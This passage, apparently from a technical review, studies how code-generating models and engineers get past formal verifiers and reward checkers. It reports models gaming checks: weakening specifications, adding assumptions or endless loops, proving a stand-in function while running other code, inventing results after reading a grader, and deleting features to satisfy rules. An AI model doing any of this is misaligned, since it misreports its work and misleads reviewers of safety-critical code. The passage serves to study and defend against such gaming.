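This is a poor example of concealment, because anyone who read the comment would have learned of the problem. A gate based only on the verdict would still have accepted the program. Ma and colleagues penalise the submitted program but not the reasoning, citing earlier work in which penalising such reasoning taught models to hide it.

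The scoring gave the model no credit for pointing out that the task was impossible, so its best honest option was to write the other methods and accept a partial score. In *Vero*, a benchmark of 43 software projects in Lean by Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), an agent can instead submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible, that several specifications contradict each other, or that the reference code is wrong. While building the benchmark, the team found several errors this way that human reviewers had missed. Because this option requires a proof, an agent can't use it simply to avoid a difficult task. A similar option would have suited the four SPARK tasks with self-contradictory postconditions.

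### How cheating spreads through training data

Cheating can also spread without reinforcement learning. In several projects, a model writes many proofs, and researchers train its next version on those that the verifier accepts. AlphaVerus, which Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck introduced in 2024, was an early example for Verus. It started from 247 small Dafny programs and translated them into Rust with proofs. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaVerus used both fixed rules and a language model to detect cheating.

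In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up*, Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced a far larger collection of 6.9 million verified Rust programs. They found that smaller models were especially prone to cheating, and warn that without a filter a model will "tend to cheat more and more". They give no figures to support this warning, but simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible.

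Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its attempts, every cheat passes, and 20% of honest attempts pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 50 cheats and 190 honest proofs, so cheats make up 21% of the new training data. If the next version of the model cheats at that rate, their share rises to 57% in the following round. The 5% is only an illustration, but the 20% is realistic, since about 19% of the distinct programs in the first round of Di and colleagues' project verified without any debugging.

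The most common cheat observed was changing the specification. In one example, a model deleted the word `ensures`, which turned the function's postconditions into preconditions. Callers then had to guarantee those conditions, so nothing was left to prove about the function. Other models added assumptions or put an infinite loop just before the function returned. Execution could never get past the loop, so Verus accepted any postcondition, just as GNATprove would for a routine that halts the processor.

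Di and colleagues compared a fingerprint of each function's specification before and after the model's work, and rejected programs with extra assumptions. The developers of Verus prevented the endless loops by requiring a reason why every loop finishes. This change protects everyone who uses a current version, whereas a filter like Di and colleagues' protects only the project that runs it.

### Protecting the specification and screening the proof

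Comparing specifications afterwards works, but not letting the model return the specification is simpler. When Strelbytska and colleagues compared eleven language models on proofs about distributed systems, each model returned only the body of the proof, and the test software inserted it into an untouched copy of the task.

Their longer runs needed more protection because they used an agent that edited files. A comparison tool required every contract, signature and piece of executable code to match the original, and allowed the agent only to add material for the proof. Another check rejected newly added trust markers, which make Verus accept something without proof. It allowed markers already in the original task because those may be legitimate. Ma and colleagues make the same allowance for assumptions that a benchmark's author wrote.

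A coding agent often has enough access to approve its own changes and so bypass an audit. Strelbytska and colleagues therefore ran the proving agent, the reviewing agent and the gatekeeping software under separate user accounts. The proving agent could submit work and read the verdicts, but it could not alter the signed record of those verdicts or merge a rejected proof into the main version.

In Vero, Ye and colleagues extract only the parts of each file that an agent may edit and place them in a fresh copy of the project. They then use Lean to list the axioms each finished proof depends on. The grader accepts Lean's three standard axioms and any others approved for that project. Finally, they use a set of rules and a language model to look for suspicious definitions.

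The strongest of the four agent configurations used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and completed 27 of the 43 projects when it had to write both the code and the proofs. It proved about 87% of all specifications. The grader had rejected 14% of the rest as cheating, or roughly 2% of the total.

In the same mode, Claude Opus 4.8 had only 21 results rejected for their axioms across 2,705 specifications, but it left 1,074 specifications with no proof. A low rejection count may therefore mean only that an agent attempted fewer of the hard proofs.

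The axiom check rejected 368 results across the benchmark, or about 1.7% if that figure covers all eight combinations of agent and task mode. Most of the rejected results used `native_decide`, a standard Lean command that proves a claim by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check it. In a project that converts data to the Base58 text format, GPT-5.5 lost 28 of 53 specifications for this reason. In the example that Ye and colleagues print, the claim is true and the command is legitimate, but the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. So some of these rejections reflect a strict standard of proof more than any attempt to deceive.

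### Why lists of forbidden constructs have gaps

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their proof check catches only the forbidden constructs on its list. Someone has to identify every way the language lets a program skip a proof, and update the list as the language changes. The specification check doesn't need such a list because it compares the specification with the original text and fails any change of substance.

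A text search can miss some forms of a listed construct. Strelbytska and colleagues check for trust markers that appear under a different name or that other code produces indirectly.

A list of permitted axioms avoids much of this problem. Lean reports which axioms a finished proof depends on, however the agent wrote it, and the grader rejects the proof if any of them isn't on the list, so nobody has to predict what an unfamiliar axiom might be called. Checking GNATprove's list of assumptions has a similar advantage over searching the text for `Assume`.

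Ye and colleagues describe a trick that needs no axiom, in which a submission redefines an ordinary operation, such as a comparison between two numbers, so that statements about it become trivially true. This changes the meaning of the specification without changing its text.

A more elaborate case came up during the development of Vero, when an agent had to find the route with the lowest total weight through a network. The agent wrote one function for the proof and defined its result as whatever answer the specification required, so proving it correct took almost no work. It then made the compiled program run a different function, an ordinary route-finding algorithm. The results matched those of the reference program on all 20,440 test networks, but nobody had proved anything about the algorithm that produced them.

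More tests of that kind would not have exposed the trick, because the program gave the right answers. A stronger specification would not have helped either, since the function in the proof satisfied it by definition. The grader now rejects any implementation that uses the language feature responsible, but that feature was added to the banned list only after an agent had used it.

### Specifications that demand too little

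An audit checks whether an existing specification has changed, so it won't reveal that the specification was weak from the start, as it may be when a model writes it. Ma and colleagues cite two studies that found such weaknesses in model-written specifications, and avoided the problem by supplying the specifications themselves. In Di and colleagues' project, a model wrote the programs, specifications and proofs. Their comparison would have caught a postcondition that disappeared during the proof, but not one that was missing to begin with.

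Strelbytska and colleagues measured one kind of weakness in translated properties. They took 16,459 properties of systems described in TLA+, a language for modelling how distributed systems behave over time, and tried to translate each one into Verus, both with a conventional program and with language-model agents. They counted a translation as trivial or vacuous if Verus accepted it with an empty proof. The conventional program produced 6,070 translations, of which 145 (2.4%) were trivial or vacuous. The agents produced 13,608 translations that they judged provable, and 1,235 (9.1%) of these were trivial or vacuous.

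The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the conventional program failed to translate most of the properties and may have failed on different kinds. A trivial translation can also be faithful if the original property was trivial. Still, trying an empty proof takes little effort and can find specifications that deserve a closer look. A SPARK team could do something similar by checking whether a body that always returns zero satisfies a new postcondition.

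Even a demanding specification can omit something important, such as efficiency. In five of the Vero runs that Ye and colleagues examined by hand, the agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that behaved correctly but was less efficient. The agents proved all 250 specifications with the simpler code, compared with 201 when they had to use the reference code. The lost efficiency may be acceptable in a library, but in a controller a late reaction can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

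A proof can also cover a program other than the one in use. Ma and colleagues tested their largest model on bug reports from real Python projects, each paired with a formal specification of the corrected behaviour. The model had to write a small program with that behaviour and prove it correct, and separately repair the project's code. In the final evaluation, 95 of the 109 small programs passed verification, but only 79 of the repairs passed the project's own tests. So in at least 16 cases, the small program passed verification but the repair failed the project's tests.

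Strelbytska and colleagues describe a system in which a group of computers elects a leader. The proving agent had to show that two computers can never lead during the same term. It declared this property false and gave a ten-step counterexample. The reviewing agent retraced the counterexample and found that the system's rules did not allow even the first step.

The proving agent then proved the property, but only because the rules contained mistakes. In any group of two or more computers, none could become a candidate, so there was never a leader. The proof was sound, and no agent had weakened the specification or added an assumption. Another property in the same file, that some computer would eventually become leader, was always false for groups of three or more.

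## Whether optimised code generators take such routes more often than engineers

Engineers and language models have both got hazardous code past checkers, but nobody in those cases gave the two groups the same work and compared the results. The word "more" also hides several questions. For N tasks, the expected number of hazards that reach accepted code by such a route is

N × a × (1 − d) × h

Here *a* is the share of tasks in which the author takes a route past the checker, *d* is the share of those routes that reviewers notice, and *h* is the share of unnoticed routes that leave a real hazard. Suppose engineers take a route in 10% of tasks, reviewers notice 50% of those routes, and 20% of the unnoticed ones leave a hazard. Then 1% of tasks end with a hidden hazard. If a generator took a route in only 5% of tasks, but reviewers noticed 20% of its routes and 30% of the unnoticed ones left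 a hazard, the figure would be slightly higher, at 1.2%.

The variety of routes also matters, because reviewers and scripts mostly check for known ones. The volume of code matters as well. The low end of Philipp's estimate for secunet is a twentyfold saving in human time. At that rate, an agent that takes such routes half as often per module as an engineer would still take them ten times as often per hour of human work.

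### Why a reward for passing could produce more

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the checker accepts. In one common method, a model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a reward *r*, which is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, give the main step of the calculation:

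A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a difficult SPARK proof. Seven fail honestly, and one passes because it excludes the awkward subprogram. The mean is 1/8, so the exclusion gets an A of about 2.65 and each honest failure gets −0.38. If four of the honest attempts had passed, they and the exclusion would each have got only 0.77. Training therefore favours excluding code more strongly when fewer honest attempts pass.

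The formula doesn't specify what the valve is for or who is responsible if there is a flood. An engineer usually knows both, although shared responsibility did little to prevent the Ariane 5 failure.

Training also involves far more attempts than any engineer makes. If an author thinks of a particular route once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer who makes 200 attempts at difficult checks has an 18% chance of finding it. A model that makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to find it, and training then makes the route more common.

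### Two training experiments

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested this argument with logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer gave the listed trains the right labels, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound", without finding any rule. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and tested the same answer again, because a list of names fails after the renaming while a real rule still works.

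Two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters trained for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the weak checker and the other from the stricter version with renamed trains. For about 250 steps, the first copy's scores on both checkers rose together. Then its score on the weak checker kept climbing while its score on the stricter one stalled, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's scores never developed such a gap.

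The two copies differed only in whether the reward had a loophole, which is close to the comparison missing from Ma and colleagues' Dafny study. The result shows that a loophole alone can cause the behaviour, at least in one small model solving puzzles.

Results for released models are less consistent. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano listed names in 184 and the larger GPT-5 in one. Models that had not been trained against automatic checkers never did this. Two OLMo 3 models that had been trained this way never did it either, but OLMo 3.1, which had more of the same training, did it in 13 of 1,000 puzzles. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

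*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) also measured how much a weak checker damages a model's work. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, and software could calculate exactly which of them mattered. The weak checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so the model could safely pass by citing nearly all of them. After training, one explanation cited eight features, though only three determined the decision.

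When the model was trained on the weak checker's score, that score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When it was trained on the true score instead, the true score reached an average of 0.871 over two runs. Training on the weak checker also did harm in all ten runs on a second implementation, clearly in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, against about 0.2 in the original setup. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

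Checkers that scored answers too generously did more damage than equally unreliable ones that scored too harshly. This suggests that, when a reward is based on GNATprove's results, proofs from false assumptions are a bigger concern than correct code that the provers can't verify.

### Which mistakes a model learns to use

Some researchers doubt that imperfect checkers matter much. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two current accounts. In one, training works despite a checker's mistakes, and any cheating was already present in the model before training. In the other, training amplifies cheating that was almost absent at first.

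Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting results by separating random mistakes from systematic ones. Suppose a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, purely by chance. The learning signal then shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With 10% wrongly accepted and 20% wrongly rejected, J is 0.7. The model still learns the right thing, only more slowly.

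A checker's systematic mistakes depend on some feature of the answer, so a model can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger like this worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

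A model also has to try a route before training can reinforce it. In one experiment from the survey, models could overwrite the software that tested their programs, but they learned to do so in only two of eight runs that used reinforcement learning alone. In another experiment, gaps in the test suites raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

Rewarding a code generator for passing GNATprove, without auditing how it passes, would probably be one of the dangerous cases. `pragma Assume (False)` always makes the checks after it pass, and secunet's agents tried assumptions and exclusions before anyone had rewarded them for doing so.

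### Penalties, instructions and harder tasks

Developers can train and instruct models against such behaviour. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared 13 models on data-processing and programming tasks that offered both honest solutions and shortcuts. One task required a model to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and worked out that the script never loaded the classifier. The model then submitted plausible invented figures with an empty file.

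Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 took them in 11.8% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Sonnet 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of the tasks, 86.2% and 87.9%, so a model can do well without taking shortcuts.

DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model as R1-Zero but had a cheating rate of only 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on example answers. The lower rate fits the argument that optimisation makes cheating more common, but the two models differed in their whole later training, so Thaman treats the result as an association.

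Thaman closed the loopholes by hiding files that contained answers, protecting the scoring software and checking the intermediate steps. This reduced the average shortcut rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the share of tasks completed hardly changed.

Harder tasks had the opposite effect, raising every model's rate when honest solutions needed about twice as many steps. Opus 4.5 went from zero to 1.2% and Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 1.8%, though neither increase is statistically significant by itself. R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3%. A low rate on routine proofs may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on the few obligations that no honest attempt has proved.

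*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, and stronger models generally cheated more. Later results from Anthropic weaken that pattern. According to *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat reduced the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

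Instructions don't always help. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

### Whether persistence helps

A model might be less likely than a person to give up on an honest proof, because it doesn't get bored with loop invariants. Helff and colleagues report the effect of extra effort on GPT-5 mini's results for the 250 hardest puzzles.

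| Reasoning effort | Found a real rule | Listed names | Failed openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Medium | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| High | 44% | 24% | 32% |

More effort produced more honest solutions and more cheating, and fewer open failures. For safety-critical code, that change is harmful overall, because a disguised failure removes the warning an engineer would get from an open one.

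Engineers under pressure may also pass the checks without removing the hazard, although there is little evidence that deadlines cause them to suppress warnings. R1-Zero's written reasoning in the classifier task also included "time constraints" as a reason to submit invented figures. Neither a model's written reasoning nor an engineer's explanation necessarily shows why they acted as they did.

### What agents do when they have to guess the intent

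Coding agents could ask about what they don't know of a project, but they seldom do. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, found that agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

Written instructions are a partial substitute. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) examined the files in which developers describe a project to coding agents. The files contained 184 checkable rules about which parts of the code may use which others, and the code already broke 33 of them when the rules were written. An agent in one of those projects would get conflicting guidance from the file and the code.

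In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) examines what agents do when the intent is unclear. Wynter planted rule violations in 25 pull requests (proposed code changes) and asked three Claude models to review the changes and fix any problems. Each model reviewed each pull request five times. Many violations were in a newly added file, so deleting the file removed both the violation and the feature.

| Runs that deleted the feature, out of 125 | Agent alone | With a checker's findings | With findings and a deletion check |
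|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The agent received findings that described where each violation was and what a repair should achieve. For Haiku and Sonnet, this information did little or nothing to prevent deletions. Telling the agent that it had removed a file worked much better.

The deletion check also had a gap, because it looked only for missing or emptied files. In 21 of the Python repairs across the whole study, the agent kept the file but removed what the pull request had added to it. Eight of these repairs happened with the deletion check switched on. Typically, the agent deleted a validator (code that rejects bad input) that relied on an import the project's rules forbade. This satisfied the rule but left the input unchecked.

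Wynter's company sells the checker, so some caution about its benefits is warranted. The agents also had no compiler. Since no engineers did the same tasks, the 44 deletions can't show that Fable 5.1 behaves worse than a person would.

### How well the routes are hidden

Some of the answers in Helff and colleagues' puzzles looked like real rules but only listed trains. GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one particular numbered car, or another numbered car, and so on through to the last. Each car belonged to only one train, so naming the cars was equivalent to listing the trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may reward concealment as well as cheating. A simpler possible explanation is that the model produced something shaped like a rule because the task asked for one. In either case, a reviewer would have the same difficulty telling the answer from a real rule.

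Thaman found an explicit explanation of the shortcut in 72% of the cases where the model's reasoning was available. The model usually presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. Someone reading the reasoning would catch many of these shortcuts, but would have no such clue in the other 28%. An engineer who silences a warning may leave no explanation, so models could be easier to audit in this respect.

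Code generators' edits may be harder to read than engineers' edits. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) compared changes by people and agents in nine collections of computer-checked mathematics. People typically changed 20 characters when they modified a definition, while agents typically changed between 84 and 150, depending on the model. A suspicious line is easier to miss in a larger edit, though the study did not cover ways of bypassing the proof checker.

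### People and agents in real repositories

The closest comparison to escape hatches comes from TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks types before a program runs. Writing `any` as a value's type switches off most checking for that value. Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, counted `any` in 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people that involved changes to types. Agents added it 2.16 times per pull request on average, nine times the human average of 0.24.

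The ratio probably overstates the difference in habits. Lee and colleagues did not match the tasks or report an adjustment for the size of each change. Agents also used more kinds of advanced type feature, including safe ones, averaging 5.5 to 6.7 per pull request against 2.7 for people. Larger or more type-heavy changes would produce both results. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about six additions, nearly three times the agents' average, so a few pull requests probably account for many of the additions. One agent, GitHub Copilot, removed `any` more often than it added it.

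Project maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the people's. The extra uses of `any` did not stop maintainers from accepting agents' code, but the acceptance rates don't show that reviewers overlooked those uses, because the work may have differed.

Other comparisons count different problems and reach different conclusions. Ghimire and Damian followed 7,480 commits, or saved changes, to find those that broke a project's stated dependency rules. *AIRA* (2026) inspected 300 files written with AI and 300 written by people for faults such as mishandled exceptions. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looked for changes to Python projects that break other code relying on them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) searched pull requests for security weaknesses, including passwords written into the source.

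| Problem | Agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of `any` added per pull request | 2.16 | 0.24 | Lee and colleagues |
| Commits that break a dependency rule | 0.29% | 0.16% | Ghimire and Damian |
| Exception-handling faults in 300 files | 61 | 43 | *AIRA* |
| Breaking changes when writing new code | 3.45% | 7.40% | *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* |
| Pull requests with passwords or keys in the source | 0.9% | 2.2% | *Not All Agents Are Equal* |

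The dependency result rests on only 14 violations and is not statistically significant. *AIRA* treats its own counts as a rough guide to direction. That caution is justified because one file supplied 22 of the 32 serious findings in its human-written TypeScript. In the Python study, agents made breaking changes more often in maintenance than in new code, at rates of 6.72% for refactoring and 9.35% for routine chores. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found no type of security weakness that was significantly more common in agents' code, whereas *SWE-chat* concluded that agent-written code introduces more vulnerabilities.

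These studies don't support a general claim that agents write more dangerous code than engineers do. The `any` result is the only large difference that involves bypassing a checker, and nobody traced those uses to failures in running programs. None of the comparisons used SPARK or MISRA C.

### An agent with permission to suppress

Counting suppressions alone would also penalise an agent that uses them properly. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that first classifies each warning as real or a false alarm, then suppresses the false alarms and repairs the rest. On 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, it classified 30.4% as false alarms.

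One of them concerned a field that the program apparently never used, and the checking tool advised deleting it. But another library generated code from the field automatically, so an agent that refused to suppress any warning would have broken the program by deleting the field. A later version of the tool stopped giving that warning.

Joos and colleagues examined 291 cases by hand, each for a different rule, and judged 91.8% of the classifications correct, which leaves about 24 mistakes. Before accepting a change, CodeCureAgent rebuilds the program, checks that the warning is gone and that no new ones have appeared, and runs the tests. A change that wrongly suppresses a warning about a real fault would normally pass all these checks, because suppressing a warning doesn't alter how the program runs.

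The 30.4% can't be compared with a human rate, because the Java study of human suppressions had no count of all the warnings developers saw. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a practice that would make such comparisons easier. Its agents add types to old JavaScript programs and may suppress an error that they can't remove without changing the program's behaviour. They mark the error for human review if it is a real bug, or add a neutral explanation if the code is valid. An auditor could then count disclosed hazards separately from false alarms.

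### An experiment on SPARK and MISRA C

A direct test would give experienced engineers and models the same programs, with the same checker and settings. The tasks could include the disconnected tank sensor, the clock counter, the oven's narrowing conversion and the stack that overflows at the 33rd bracket. Some tasks should need a legitimate exception to the rules, such as for access to hardware, and a few should have contracts that no program can satisfy. Engineers and models would get credit for reporting an impossible contract.

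The experiment needs three versions of one model to isolate the effect of optimisation: the original, a copy trained on the checker's verdict alone, and a copy trained on the verdict with an integrity audit. Comparing the copies would show the effect of the reward, and comparing each with the engineers would show whether it passes the checks while keeping the hazard more often than they do. A randomly chosen half of the engineers should work to a tight deadline, because the effect of time pressure is still mostly a guess.

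The researchers should save every version that an author submits to the checker. Finished code doesn't show the routes that an author tried and abandoned, and the researchers need those to measure how often authors attempt such routes and how many kinds they find. Someone other than the reviewers would then put the finished code's formatting and comments into a common style, keeping any admission that a check remains unproved. The reviewers would examine this code for a fixed time without knowing who wrote it.

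Finally, the researchers would test all the finished programs for the hazard, including those in which reviewers found nothing. They would input the sensor value of 255, start the counter near its maximum and send a message with 33 opening brackets. A program that passes every check might still flood the plant, while one that includes a justification for a warning might handle the fault correctly.

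The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hazard rates *p* and *q* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

finished programs. If the rates are 10% and 20%, that is 196 per group. If they are 2% and 4%, it is more than 1,100. Each engineer would probably complete several tasks, and one person's programs tend to resemble each other. With five tasks each and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the 196 becomes about 353 programs, or 71 engineers.

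Finding 71 engineers who know SPARK could be the hardest part of the experiment. The engineers would also know they were being watched, which might make them more careful than they are at work. The researchers could estimate that effect by applying the same hazard tests to code that the engineers' employers had accepted before the experiment.
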